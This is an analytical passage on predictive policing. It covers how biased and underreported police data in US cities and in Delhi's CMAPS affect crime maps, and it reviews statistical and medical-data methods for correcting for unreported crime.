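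The Justice Department found that from 2005 to 2011 New Orleans police made unlawful stops, searches and arrests, and failed to investigate violence against women properly. It concluded that the racial gap in arrests of young people was too large for differences in offending to explain. In 2012 the city began using software from the data company Palantir, under a contract that the public and some senior officials did not know about. City presentations show that the software's data included police reports, calls for service and cards that officers filled in after stopping people.

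Police records entered the New Orleans system, but the presentations do not show whether those records included unlawful stops and arrests from before 2012. Richardson and colleagues find it suspicious that the system described the people involved in violence as mostly young, Black and male, the group that police had targeted, though they accept that there could be other explanations. The resemblance between the description and the targeted group is weak evidence of tainted data, because the description also covered victims, and police learn of nearly all murders regardless of how they treat suspects. The city cancelled the contract in 2018.

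In Maricopa County, Arizona, a federal court ruled in 2013 that the sheriff's office had stopped and detained Latino drivers unconstitutionally. Three years later, a court found that several of the sheriff's officers had deliberately disobeyed the ruling. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that the office had its own prediction system. Four cities in the county had tried or bought one, and at least two of them shared data with the sheriff, but no document shows that the sheriff's records entered the software.

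Biased traffic stops would not have affected PredPol's predictions in Mesa, one of the four cities, if the software used only reports of crimes such as burglary. But unreported crimes could still have affected them. The Justice Department said that the sheriff's conduct had created a "wall of distrust" that made victims and witnesses less willing to come forward.

Most of the 13 jurisdictions agreed to improve how they collected or reviewed data, but none of the legal agreements restricted the use of records from the period of misconduct.

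### Using prediction to study the police

Prediction models can also help researchers examine policing. In 2022, Rotaru and colleagues at the University of Chicago published an algorithm that used public records to predict violent and property crime in Chicago. It linked small areas in a network so that past events in one could help predict events in another. The team modelled arrests separately and compared how crime and arrests changed in rich and poor neighbourhoods.

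When crime rose in wealthier areas, arrests rose too, but in poorer areas arrest rates fell although crime did not. Ziosi and Pruss (2024) report in *Evidence of What, for Whom?* that the team attributed this to limited police resources and a tendency to put wealthy neighbourhoods first. The result fits the low arrest rates that Fogliato and colleagues found in places such as Memphis. But the team measured crime with police records, and acknowledged that no statistical adjustment could reliably remove the bias in them. Differences in the types of crime could also explain part of the pattern, since some crimes are much easier to solve than others.

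Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 people, mostly from the Chicago area, about what the finding meant. Seven worked for community organisations, six were researchers and five worked in or with the public sector. They drew very different conclusions from the same evidence of bias:

- Reform: some researchers and police officers wanted to distribute patrols more fairly. One researcher said that poor neighbourhoods were "both over- and under-policed at the same time".
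- Reaffirm: one officer denied that there was any bias and said that police went where the data sent them.
- Reject: some people from community organisations wanted police to stop using such tools, because the data reflected racism.
- Reveal: other researchers and activists collected their own data on police misconduct.
- Reframe and repair: many people from community organisations blamed segregation and poverty for crime, and wanted money to go to neighbourhoods instead of police technology.

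The sample is too small to show how common each view is, and only eight interviewees knew the algorithm directly. Ziosi and Pruss also disclose that they oppose such tools. Still, the interviews show why evidence of bias does not settle what to do about it. Someone who believes that patrols keep people safe will see too few arrests in poor areas as a reason to send more officers, while someone who sees patrols as harmful will not.

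No police department was using the algorithm when the interviews were published. One of its developers did not want it used to decide where patrols went, but one of the officers hoped to acquire it.

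## Delhi's CMAPS and the call data behind it

In 2015 Delhi Police began work on a place-based system, the Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System (CMAPS). Its main data source is emergency calls, whereas PredPol used crimes that police had already recorded. The control room logs a call before a police station can refuse to open a case with an FIR, so call data avoid one of the largest gaps in Indian crime records. But they have other gaps, including those caused by who calls and how staff log what callers say.

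### What the police ordered and what they got

In December 2015 the police made an agreement with the Advanced Data Processing Research Institute, part of India's space agency. The developers were to finish the system in four phases by December 2018. *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India*, by the digital rights group SFLC.in, describes CMAPS as a web application for every police station in Delhi, with live hot spot maps and tools for analysing criminal behaviour and suspects.

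India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examined CMAPS as part of a wider audit of the Delhi Police. The report, CAG (2020), went to Parliament on 23 September 2020. In September 2019, nine months after the deadline, CMAPS still drew its data largely from the emergency call system and lacked its advanced modules. The auditors found no record of contact between the police and the developer after March 2018.

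Other accounts list more data sources for CMAPS. SFLC.in includes the national case database and archived crime data. Shivangi Narayan, a sociologist who did fieldwork with Delhi Police in 2017, writes in The Polis Project's *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal* that the crime maps used FIRs as well as calls. The audit is better evidence of what the police had received by 2019, and SFLC.in's list may describe what was planned. Narayan saw the maps herself, so some of them may well have included FIRs.

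More recent evidence also suggests that the predictive part never came into use. For *Predictive Hotspot Mapping for Data-driven Crime Prediction* (2026), Sriram, Sinha and Choudhary worked with Delhi Police on a new model and interviewed the head of the police control room and three patrol officers. They report that the police were not using any predictive tools and that the idea was new to the force, which is surprising because the force had ordered a prediction system in 2015. They do not date the interviews.

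The control room did have a program called CMap, which shows the density of emergency calls over the past year. Staff update it every month and use it to list the places with the most calls. District commanders suggest changes to the list, and the control room decides where patrol vans should wait. CMap may be the part of CMAPS that the developers finished, since the names and the data are so similar, but Sriram and colleagues do not say so. CMap also makes a simple prediction, since the vans go to the past year's busiest places.

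### From the phone call to the map

Suppose a thief snatches a woman's necklace in the street and she calls the emergency number. The system records the date and time automatically. The call taker types a description of the place, often in a mix of English and Hindi, categorises the incident and sends the nearest van. The crew decides whether a crime took place and, if so, hands the case to the local police station, which may register an FIR.

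Police sources told Sriram and colleagues that less than 15% of calls about street crime become formal complaints. Some victims don't want to spend time on a case, and others leave before the police van arrives. Stations probably also turn some away, as they do with other thefts. A map of FIRs would therefore miss more than 85% of these calls. Delhi Police consider calls a better measure of street crime than registered cases, which is probably true for robbery and snatching.

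Calls can still give a distorted picture of crime. In *Data in New Delhi's Predictive Policing System* (2020), Vidushi Marda and Narayan identify three types of bias in the Delhi data, using terms from research on machine learning:

- **Historical bias** comes from prejudice and inequality that existed before anyone collected the data.
- **Representation bias** arises when the data include too much about some groups and too little about others.
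- **Measurement bias** arises when the recorded quantity is a poor measure of the one that matters, especially if it is worse for some groups than for others.

Representation bias begins with who calls the police. Call takers told Narayan that only poor people call the emergency number, not people in "posh areas". Wealthier residents may have private guards or know an officer they can contact directly. Narayan does not give call counts for rich and poor areas, so the call takers' impression could be wrong, but it resembles the pattern in Bogotá, where one of the richest districts had the lowest reporting rate.

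Historical bias can affect how call takers categorise incidents. Some call takers believed that people in poor areas were always fighting each other, and that women who reported sexual harassment often wanted to teach a man a lesson. Police officers also told Narayan that callers exaggerate, for instance by claiming that a lost wallet was full of cash. A call taker with these beliefs might log a robbery in a slum as a quarrel, which would keep it off a map of robberies. Narayan warns that such errors can happen but does not estimate how often they do.

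The next step is to find the location, where measurement bias can arise. Narayan found that call takers worked with a poor database of addresses, which was especially bad for people in temporary settlements without standard addresses. Sriram and colleagues' data show how much work it takes to put Delhi's calls on a map. They received 65,057 records of street-crime calls from October 2019 to March 2021, and lost almost a third of them in two steps:

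| Step | Records left |
|---|---|
| Records from the police | 65,057 |
| After removing repeat calls about the same incident | 51,230 |
| After removing calls without a usable location | 45,935 |

Only about 60% of the incidents came with coordinates. For the rest, the researchers used Google's mapping service to convert the typed description into coordinates. They discarded calls whose description was too vague, and those placed more than five kilometres from the police station responsible for the case. The average station covers seven square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 1.5 kilometres, so a call could be placed in the wrong neighbourhood and still pass the check.

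The researchers do not say which areas lost the most calls. If most of the lost calls came from informal settlements, the ranking of places could change.

Repeat calls can also distort a map. Sriram and colleagues looked for descriptions with nearly the same wording and found that about a fifth of the original records were duplicates. A robbery in a crowded market may prompt more calls than one in an empty lane, so CMap will exaggerate crime in busy places if it counts every call.

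Finally, police officers have to interpret the maps. One policeman told Narayan that "Muslim areas" were responsible for crime in Delhi, then showed her recent maps on which those areas looked free of crime. When she pointed this out, he said the residents went to richer areas to steal and did not want police attention at home. Narayan found that officers treated such maps as exceptions, but took even a small increase in a slum or an immigrant neighbourhood as proof that its residents were criminals. Removing bias from the data would not change how officers like these use the maps.

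### Which way the errors point

Frequent calling raises a poor area's count, while dismissed calls and bad addresses lower it. The example below uses invented percentages to compare two places with the same number of robberies.

| | Informal settlement | Wealthy neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Robberies in a year | 100 | 100 |
| Share that someone phones in | 70% | 45% |
| Share of those calls logged as robbery | 80% | 95% |
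| Share of those placed in the right area | 75% | 98% |
| Robberies on the map | 42 | 42 |

The errors happen to cancel out here, so the map correctly shows equal crime. Suppose the police improve their address database until they can locate 98% of calls from both areas. The settlement then has 55 robberies on the map, 31% more than the wealthy neighbourhood, although the actual number of robberies hasn't changed in either area. If instead the address database stays the same and call takers log only 60% of the settlement's robbery calls correctly, its count falls to about 32.

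Misplaced calls may also add to the count elsewhere. If a call taker can't find a lane in a settlement and enters the nearest market as the location, the market looks more dangerous than it is.

Marda and Narayan conclude that the way Delhi Police collect and use data disproportionately harms vulnerable groups. Their evidence shows several ways this could happen, but not whether the maps overstate or understate crime in poor areas overall. An overcount could bring more police surveillance, and robbery victims could wait longer for a police van if crime is undercounted.

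### How well past calls predict later ones

Nobody has published an accuracy test of CMAPS. According to SFLC.in, Indian authorities have often refused requests for information about predictive policing systems, citing commercial confidentiality or blanket exemptions. The public therefore cannot see basic details such as training data and accuracy figures.

The closest substitute is Sriram and colleagues' test of their own model on Delhi's calls. The model is an elaborate density map in which each past call raises the estimated density near its location and its time on a 24-hour clock, so a robbery at 9 p.m. counts more towards the evening forecast than the morning one. The model gives each of the past 52 weeks its own weight, estimated from the data, and spreads each call's effect less widely where calls are dense.

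The team divided Delhi into 36,263 cells of about 200 by 200 metres and made forecasts for 25 weeks, from October 2020 to March 2021. They measured how many of each week's calls came from the 20% of the city with the highest predicted density. The ranges below cover six periods of the day.

| Method | Share of calls in the top 20% of the area |
|---|---|
| Density map of the previous week | 50–61% |
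| Density map of the previous 52 weeks | 68–75% |
| New model | 76–80% |

The new model was the most accurate at every time of day. But it captured only 2 to 9 percentage points more than the method in the second row, which resembles CMap in that both use a year of calls. So most of the new model's accuracy comes from data on where people called during the past year.

The 80% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a fifth of Delhi is about 300 square kilometres. PredPol's boxes in Los Angeles covered a far smaller share of the land. Some parts of Delhi also have very little street crime, so a forecaster could do fairly well just by leaving them out. The Jaffarpur Kalan police station, on the city's rural edge, had three incidents in ten weeks, while neighbouring Chhawla had 32.

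Location errors matter a great deal in this model. In the last week of the test, the typical hill had a standard deviation of roughly 50 to 80 metres east to west and 85 to 120 metres north to south, so a robbery that police placed 500 metres from where it happened would add almost nothing to the right cell. Like other tests on held-out records, this one could not detect such errors if police kept placing calls from the same lane at the same wrong point.

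Sriram and colleagues also want patrol officers to mark places where they expect crime in eBeat Book, an app the officers already carry. Officers may know about a new bus stop or a broken street light before any crime there shows up in the data. The team had no real predictions from officers, so they simulated them by moving some of the next week's actual incidents a short distance at random.

The model scored 0.909 without this help, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is close to perfect. It scored 0.948 when the simulated officers knew roughly half of the next week's incidents to within 100 metres. When they knew roughly a tenth of them to within a kilometre, it scored 0.904, slightly worse than with no help.

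These simulated officers mark only places near actual incidents, so they are much better informed than real officers and have no prejudices. The policeman who blamed "Muslim areas" might mark those areas every week, regardless of the call data. The simulation therefore shows how much accurate tips could help, but not whether Delhi's officers would provide them.

### Do patrols influence the calls?

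A London School of Economics blog post cites Marda and Narayan's paper as evidence that CMAPS has a feedback loop like the one critics describe in the United States. The paper gives reasons to worry about the data, but nobody has measured a feedback loop in Delhi.

Incidents that police discover themselves drive this kind of feedback loop. A map made only from emergency calls leaves out most of them, because an officer who finds drugs during a search does not need to call the emergency number. An area whose residents call more readily may keep getting too many patrols, but its share of patrols should not keep growing.

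Patrols could still affect how often people call. A van that arrives quickly may encourage neighbours to phone next time, while a victim near a parked van can walk over to it instead of calling. The patrol officers told Sriram and colleagues that visible police usually deter street crime, though thieves sometimes steal near a van if a road divider or heavy traffic blocks its way.

Researchers cannot compare calls from a Delhi street when a police van was there with calls when it was not, because the control room did not store the vans' past positions. With 802 patrol vehicles, Delhi should otherwise be a good place to study these effects. About 350 of the vehicles wait at a fixed point and return there after each call, while 118 anti-street-crime vans move around constantly. The head of the control room said the police could start storing the positions if it would help with prediction.

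Adding FIRs to the map would increase the risk of a feedback loop, because FIRs include offences that officers discover, and police stations are not spread evenly across Delhi. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an Indian think tank, studied the locations of police stations and surveillance cameras and concluded that some groups are likely to face more surveillance than others. Outside central government areas, nearly half of the places it classed as over-policed had a significant Muslim population. Judging how unequal policing is would require comparing that share with the share in the rest of the city.

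### Errors in the case database

The natural source of FIRs for CMAPS is the national case database, the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS). The CAG auditors found serious problems with Delhi's data in it. Some entries were junk, and in December 2017 the General Diary that stations keep had 25,986 blank entries. The police had also loaded older records without validating them.

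Stations use the diary for many purposes besides recording crime, so a blank entry does not necessarily mean a missing crime. But blank entries make the database an unreliable count of activity, and a program that treats each entry as an event would learn from thousands of empty ones. Unvalidated older records are a bigger problem for a crime map. A wrong date or police station could put a burglary in the wrong year or the wrong part of the city, and old records have considerable influence on a model that looks for long-term patterns.

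So the missing connection between CMAPS and the case database may have done less harm than the auditors implied. Until the police had cleaned the data, connecting the two would have added errors along with the extra crime records.

### How police registers label people

Indian police also keep registers of people they expect to commit crimes. Narayan (2021) argues in *Guilty Until Proven Guilty* that understanding digital policing in India should start with these paper registers. They disproportionately list Dalits (people from castes once treated as "untouchable"), indigenous people and immigrants.

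The practice resembles a British colonial system that classified whole tribes as criminal by birth. Dalit and Muslim men from slums are over-represented in categories such as "habitual offender" and "bad character" in Delhi's registers, according to Narayan's article for The Polis Project.

A person can attract police attention without a conviction. Officers told Narayan that they watch residents of their patrol area for anything that doesn't add up, such as a boy from a poor family with a new bike. They said such a boy usually turned out to have links with a gang or a drug dealer. But if officers mostly check boys from poor families, they will find such links mostly among those boys. Each check may also produce another note about the same boy, which makes him look more suspicious to the next officer.

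Digitising the registers can hide how weak the original evidence was. A handwritten entry may show that an officer acted on a rumour, while a database may keep only the label "habitual offender". The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, argues that digital records obscure the caste bias behind such labels and provide a basis for prediction systems that repeat it.

If police watch registered people more closely, a label like this could help a model predict arrests without helping it predict offences. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe the same problem with location. Place-based models could also have this problem if developers added the addresses of registered people.

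None of this shows that caste labels affected the CMAPS maps. Emergency calls do not depend on who is in a register, and the tools for analysing suspects would have been part of the advanced modules, which were missing in 2019. The labels can still influence officers directly. The eBeat Book app gives officers information about recently released criminals, and some already watch the areas where those people operate.

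Narayan develops the argument at greater length in her book, *Predictive Policing and The Construction of The 'Criminal'*. Her evidence comes from observation and interviews, which are well suited to showing how officers decide whom to suspect but cannot show what share of the registers' entries is unjustified. Measuring that share would require checking a sample of entries against court records.

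### Newer systems

Delhi's newer AI projects focus more on cameras than on crime maps. Amar Ujala's *सेफ सिटी प्रोजेक्ट* (2026) describes a surveillance system under the city's Safe City project that is meant to identify 50 million faces, more than twice Delhi's population. Face recognition is a different task from crime prediction, but the two can use some of the same police records. Telangana's TSCOP app, launched in 2018, lets officers on patrol photograph a suspect and search for the face in the national case database. If the database labels someone a habitual offender because of their caste, an officer can bring up that label wherever they photograph the person.

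The Safe City project began in 2018 in eight large cities, including Delhi, to make public places safer for women. SFLC.in reports that the project also allowed states to use technology to find hot spots of crimes against women. Few victims in Delhi report sexual harassment, so if police choose the hot spots from their own records, they will miss places where women are often harassed but rarely report it.

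Police forces outside Delhi are trying prediction too. *Building the case for restricted use of predictive policing tools in India* (Vats, 2022) describes its spread across several states. Police in Akola, Maharashtra, have a system called Trinetra that learns from similar records. SFLC.in says there is little or no public information on how Indian forces clean the data for such systems, or whether they measure error rates.

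The planned features of Smart Prahari, another new system, include forecasts of when offences are likely and live GPS tracking of patrol vehicles, according to Indian Masterminds' *When AI Becomes the Policeman's Sixth Sense*. If police store the vehicle positions alongside the crime records, researchers could study the effect of patrols by comparing what happens in an area with and without one, which they cannot do with Delhi's past data.

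## Correcting the data

Dropping drug offences and arrests from the training data removes much of what officers discover themselves, and reforms such as women's help desks get more complaints registered. Neither approach adds crimes that nobody reported. Researchers have used surveys and statistical models to estimate unreported crime, and have also looked for it in the records of other services.

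### Dividing by the reporting rate

The simplest correction is

estimated crimes = predicted records ÷ reporting rate

If a model predicts ten reported burglaries in a district where victims report 20% of burglaries, the estimated total is 50. This assumes that police record every report and discover no burglaries themselves. Otherwise, the analyst should first subtract the incidents police discovered, then divide by the reporting rate times the recording rate. In the invented example of two neighbourhoods, Westside's 84 records become 81 ÷ (0.36 × 0.90) = 250 burglaries and Eastside's 98 become 95 ÷ (0.50 × 0.95) = 200, which correctly ranks Westside first.

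In their simulation of Bogotá, Akpinar and colleagues tried a simple correction: they divided each cell's prediction by its district's reporting rate, then chose the 50 highest cells again. In the districts they display, the average number of hot spots was then at least as close to the number from complete data as before.

But many of the hot spots were in the wrong cells. In Usaquén, the lowest true crime rate among the chosen cells was well below its level with complete data, so some cells with too little crime to justify a patrol got one. In Engativá, this minimum rate seemed to be further from the right level than it was without any correction. Rescaling a moving average caused the same problem.

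Dividing by one number raises every cell in a district by the same proportion, so it cannot change their order. Take two cells in a district where victims report 13% of burglaries:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Both cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglaries | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Reported burglaries | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Reported burglaries ÷ 0.13 | 23 | 31 | 54 |

The corrected total is nearly right, but the quieter cell ranks first. With these numbers of burglaries, chance alone would give the quieter cell more reports than the busier one about 22% of the time, and the same number another 15%.

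Akpinar and colleagues conclude that a full correction would need a reporting rate for every cell, which would require a separate survey in each of hundreds of small areas. Even those rates would not have helped in their simulation, because every crime in a district had the same chance of being reported. The errors came from chance differences in which crimes went unreported. Several years of data would average out much of this randomness in the background rate, but the model still could not raise today's prediction in response to a burglary last night that no one reported.

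Reporting rates also vary within real districts. Suppose two cells have equal crime, but victims report 10% of it in one and 30% in the other. Dividing both cells' reported counts by the district average of 20% still makes the second cell's estimate three times the first's.

The survey's estimate of the reporting rate is also uncertain. Usaquén's 13% is probably based on only about 95 victims, so the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 20%. Ten reports could then represent between 50 and 167 crimes. Districts with low reporting rates have the widest ranges, and their data most need correcting.

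*Surveying Residential Burglaries* (2012) uses a range of reporting rates to estimate burglaries in ten North Carolina cities. In 2009, the US victimization survey put the reporting rate for burglary at 57.3%, so a city with 1,000 recorded burglaries would have had about 1,745. If the rate could lie anywhere between 52% and 63%, to take an invented interval, the city would have had between 1,587 and 1,923 burglaries. A city with 1,100 recorded burglaries would have had between 1,746 and 2,115, so an analyst could not be sure which city had more. The study takes its interval from the national survey and assumes that each city's rate falls inside it. This assumption is generous because the interval reflects the size of the national sample, not how much cities differ.

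### Rates for smaller areas

Small area estimation is a cheaper substitute for hundreds of local surveys. Statisticians use a national survey to find out which kinds of people report crime, then apply the results to the census profile of each neighbourhood. ADR UK's *Measuring the dark figure of crime* lists several British studies of this kind, including the Manchester simulation by Buil-Gil and colleagues.

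The Manchester results suggest that errors are smaller in larger areas. The standard deviation of the share of crime unknown to the police was 3.3 percentage points across the smallest census areas, 1.4 across areas of about 1,500 residents, 0.8 across areas of about 7,200 and 0.6 across wards. The police knew about every theft of personal property in one of the smallest areas and about none in another.

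Police could get a fairer ranking by predicting crime for larger areas. In areas of about 1,500 residents, the highest share of crime known to police was about 1.26 times the lowest, compared with almost twice the lowest in the smallest areas. But officers in a patrol car can't watch an area of 1,500 residents in a twenty-minute visit, and hot spot policing depends on targeting a few streets.

Dividing recorded crime by the rates predicted for Manchester would hardly change a crime map, because those rates are so similar across the city. Either people in Manchester report crime fairly evenly, or the characteristics that the survey and the census both measure explain little about who reports. In the survey, police knew of 34% of vehicle crimes against people in both the most and the least deprived areas. For violence, they knew of 43% in the most deprived areas and 36% in the least deprived.

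The simulation also leaves out crimes against people who live elsewhere, which make up about 26% of the total and cluster in the city centre. Buil-Gil and colleagues compared their simulated police records with real ones and found a rank correlation of 0.41 across areas of about 1,500 residents. That correlation is too weak to justify moving patrols based on the estimates, and the team did not design the simulation for that purpose.

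### Why counts alone are not enough

Other methods try to estimate the number of crimes and the reporting rate together from the police counts. Let λ be the expected number of crimes in a place and p the chance that each one is reported. If crimes happen independently, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events, with an average of λ × p. All pairs of λ and p with the same product fit the data equally well. As *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) points out, one solution that always fits is p = 1, meaning that every crime was reported.

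Researchers need outside information to separate the two factors, and there are a few places to find it.

A victimization survey can supply a plausible range for λ, p or both. Murder counts can also help, because police record nearly all murders. Suppose two districts each have ten murders, but one has 400 recorded robberies and the other 240. If the true ratio of robberies to murders is the same in both, the second district's robberies are 60% as likely to be recorded as the first's. This is enough to rank the districts, but the equal ratio is a strong assumption. The method is also useless for small cells, because most have no murders in a given year.

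To separate how much crime occurs from how much is reported, researchers can use a variable that affects only one of the two. *Underreporting of Intimate Partner Violence in Brazil* (2025) explains that a model of survey data needs a variable that changes a person's risk of violence but not their willingness to report it. Such variables are hard to find. Poverty, for instance, may affect both. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) shows how to include predictors of reporting in a model of counts, but applies the method to tuberculosis, not crime.

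### A model of campus sexual assault

In *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, Bradshaw and Blei (2024) tested the approach on crime. US colleges must publish the number of sexual assaults reported to them each year. The study covers 1,973 colleges from 2014 to 2019, and 42% of the annual figures are zero.

A Bayesian model starts from a range of plausible values, called a prior, and narrows it to fit the data. Bradshaw and Blei took their priors from the national victimization survey. For a typical college, they started with about 4 assaults a year per 1,000 students and a reporting rate of about 22%, with wide ranges around both. They let expected assaults vary with the college's size, its setting (urban, suburban or rural) and how unequal the numbers of men and women were. The reporting rate could vary with the share of women, the share of students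 on federal grants for low-income families, and whether the college was a two-year or a religious one.

Reported assaults rose by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018. By the model's estimates, most of the increase came from higher reporting. The estimated share of assaults that were reported rose from 17% to 24%, while the estimated number of assaults stayed between 2.6 and 2.8 per 1,000 students. Estimated reporting rates differed much more between individual colleges. In 2019, Randolph College had four reports and an estimated reporting rate of 53%, while the University of South Carolina's Columbia campus had five reports and a rate of 14%. Dividing reports by the reporting rate gives roughly 8 assaults at Randolph and 36 at South Carolina.

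These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. Bradshaw and Blei show with simulated data that more observations make the estimate of λ × p more precise but leave much of the uncertainty about p. Their model accurately predicted a fifth of the data that they had held back, but that data also consists of reports, so the test cannot show whether the model correctly separated the crime rate from the reporting rate.

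The estimates also depend on the choice of predictors. Colleges with more low-income students had lower estimated reporting rates, but the model includes income only in its formula for reporting, so those estimates could be lower simply because the colleges had fewer assaults. Bradshaw and Blei cite research that links income to reporting, which makes their choice reasonable, but the campus data can't confirm it.

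*A Unified Bayesian Framework for Modeling Measurement Error in Multinomial Data* (2023) presents a method to correct for crimes that police put in the wrong category. The method was tested on police data, and one version used a 2002 audit of three police agencies in a mostly rural south-eastern state. The paper warns that unrepresentative or inaccurate outside information "may do more harm than good" and recommends checking a sample of the records under study. A police force could do this by auditing a few hundred call logs from each station, though the audit would reveal only recording errors, not crimes whose victims never called.

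### Building the correction into a prediction model

*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (Wu and Frias-Martinez, 2024) presents a neural network with two branches. One predicts the true number of crimes in a census tract the next day from past recorded crimes and mobile phone data on people's movements. The other estimates the reporting rate from census data, using only poverty and unemployment for property crime. The network multiplies the two estimates and is trained by comparing the product with recorded crime. It then chooses hot spots using only the estimate of true crime.

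One corrected model was trained on 2020 data from Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis. Its predictions were fairer to racial minorities than those of uncorrected models, but less accurate.

Wu and Frias-Martinez measured the loss of accuracy against recorded crime, so it is not necessarily a fault. Most of their fairness measures rely on the same records.

A bigger concern is that the network has no outside data on reporting. It separates the two factors by assuming that, after accounting for past crime and movement, poverty and unemployment affect property crime records only through reporting. If poor areas actually have more or less burglary for other reasons, some of that difference will end up in the estimated reporting rate. The past crimes in the first branch are also recorded crimes, so its estimate of "true" crime starts from incomplete data. The results show that the correction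 changes who lives in the predicted hot spots, but not that it moves the hot spots closer to where crime happens.

Cernat, Pina-Sánchez and Buil-Gil instead combine police figures with survey estimates for England and Wales. Their model treats the two as imperfect measures of the same hidden crime rate and estimates the errors in each. This is a sounder way to correct the data, but it works only for areas large enough to have both sources.

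### Asking how much the errors matter

If the true reporting rate is out of reach, an analyst can at least find out whether a conclusion depends on it. The Recounting Crime project, a group of British researchers, has published free software for this kind of sensitivity analysis. Pina-Sánchez, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the impact of measurement error in police recorded crime rates*, describe four steps:

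1. Run the analysis on police data as usual.
2. Choose a plausible range for the share of crimes that police record, and another for how strongly that share varies with the factor under study.
3. Divide the recorded crime rates by each combination of values.
4. Repeat the analysis with each corrected set and compare the results.

They applied this to collective efficacy, meaning trust between neighbours and their willingness to step in against trouble. Across 982 London neighbourhoods, police recorded an average of 2.71 incidents of criminal damage per 1,000 residents. Neighbourhoods one standard deviation higher on collective efficacy had 0.26 fewer, after allowing for unemployment, ethnicity and age.

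The researchers assumed that police record between 25% and 45% of criminal damage. If police record 25% everywhere, the true effect is about four times as large as the effect on recorded crime, or 1.04 fewer incidents per 1,000 residents. The average rate also quadruples, so the reduction is still about 10%.

The result is more sensitive to uneven recording. Neighbours who trust each other may be more willing to call the police, in which case the data understate how much less damage their areas suffer. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues think this is more likely than the reverse, and they describe the effect as robust. But they also included the possibility that the recorded share of damage falls by 10% for each standard deviation increase in collective efficacy, which by a rough calculation would eliminate the effect.

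The project built the software for research on the causes of crime, but an analyst could use the same idea to rank hot spots. Suppose police record between 30% and 45% of burglaries in each cell. A cell with 12 records has had at least 27 burglaries (12 ÷ 0.45), and a cell with 7 records has had at most 23 (7 ÷ 0.30), so the first ranks higher whatever the true shares are. A cell with 9 records could have had 30, so it may or may not rank below the first. Commanders could then rely on the rankings that hold across the whole range and look for other evidence where the order is uncertain.

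The article for CREST reports that taking logarithms of crime rates can reduce or remove the bias in many statistical models. The logarithm of recorded crime is the logarithm of true crime plus the logarithm of the share of crime that is recorded, so if that share is unrelated to the other variables, it no longer distorts the estimated effects. This doesn't help in deciding where to send patrols, because taking logarithms leaves the ranking of cells by recorded crime unchanged.

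### Ambulance records

Ambulance crews treat many victims of violence who never speak to the police, and their systems log the time and place of each call-out automatically. The largest attempt to compare the two sources, Sutherland, Strang and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking Violent Crime with Ambulance Data*, covers Birmingham, Coventry and Wolverhampton. The team had 36,639 ambulance records of violent injuries and 132,317 police records of violent crimes, and looked for pairs close together in time and space. The share that matched depended on how close they had to be:

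| Distance rule, with a six-hour window | Ambulance incidents found in police data |
|---|---|
| Same postcode | 10% |
| Same 30-metre square | 10% |
| Same 100-metre square | 24% |
| Same 200-metre square | 34% |

Sutherland and colleagues conclude that 66% to 90% of the ambulance incidents are missing from police data, and that adding medical records could raise the count of violent offences by 15% to 20%.

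Police probably knew about many more of these incidents than were matched to crime records, because they made about 55% of the ambulance calls. So even under the loosest matching rule, at least a fifth of the incidents involved a police call but had no matching crime record. Officers may have failed to record a crime, or recorded it at a different time or place. About a third of the matched cases fitted only after the researchers allowed the date to differ by a day. An analyst who added the unmatched ambulance records to the police data would therefore count some assaults twice.

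Ambulance records can also give the wrong location for an incident. The researchers listed the ten postcodes where ambulance incidents most exceeded police records, and over half contained a police station. Injured people had probably gone there for help, and the ambulance service had logged where it collected them. A model trained on that data could send patrols to police stations instead of the places where people were injured.

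Results elsewhere vary widely. Sutherland and colleagues cite a study of Peterborough in which 62% of ambulance calls for violence appeared in police data, though about half of the ambulance hot spots did not overlap with police ones. *Overcoming unreported violence using place based ambulance data* found that police in the Thames Valley did not know the location of nearly eight in ten assaults. In Seattle, *Going Beyond the Blue* found that medical call-outs were as concentrated as police records and revealed additional places with violence. Some of this variation must come from the matching rules, so none of these figures is a reliable reporting rate.

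The Thames Valley study also simulated police use of the ambulance data and estimated that it would prevent 113 to 116 serious injuries a year. This forecast depends on assumptions about how well patrols work. Sutherland and colleagues call the value of ambulance data for preventing violence "still unproven".

Ambulance data miss assaults that cause little or no injury, along with threats and most robberies. They contain nothing about burglary or car theft, the crimes the Los Angeles model predicted.

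### Hospitals and the Cardiff programme

Hospitals see some victims whom ambulance crews do not, because many people make their own way to an emergency department. But hospitals also miss some victims. Richards (2026), in *Intersection of Healthcare Crime Data*, cites an analysis of north-west England in which a third of patients with injuries from violence were treated only by ambulance staff.

Hospital records are harder to map. In the West Midlands data, over a quarter had no location, and the records gave the day of the week the violence happened but not the date. Patients may arrive days later and not remember exactly where they were.

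Cardiff supplemented police records of violence with information from its emergency department. Under a programme that the surgeon Jonathan Shepherd developed, receptionists asked assault patients where and when they were attacked and with what weapon, and recorded the answers. The hospital removed patients' names and passed the details to the police and the city council, which used them to direct patrols and deal with problem bars.

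Curtis Florence and colleagues evaluated the programme in the *BMJ* in 2011. Hospital admissions for violence in Cardiff fell from seven to five a month per 100,000 people, while in similar cities without the programme they rose from five to eight. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that admissions were 42% lower than they would have been without the programme. Police-recorded woundings rose in Cardiff, but by much less than in the other cities. Recorded minor assaults rose relative to those cities, which could reflect better reporting.

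This is the strongest evidence that outside records can help to prevent crime, partly because hospital admissions do not depend on what police write down. But the programme ran in only one city and was not randomly assigned. The council's work with bars may also account for part of the fall, so the result does not show how much came from better-targeted patrols. Like ambulance data, hospital data miss property crime, and they undercount domestic violence when victims hide the cause of an injury.

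### Calls for service

Of these alternatives, only emergency calls cover burglary and theft. They add the most information where police stations turn away many complaints, as in Delhi, but little in England and Wales, except about harassment and disputes between neighbours.

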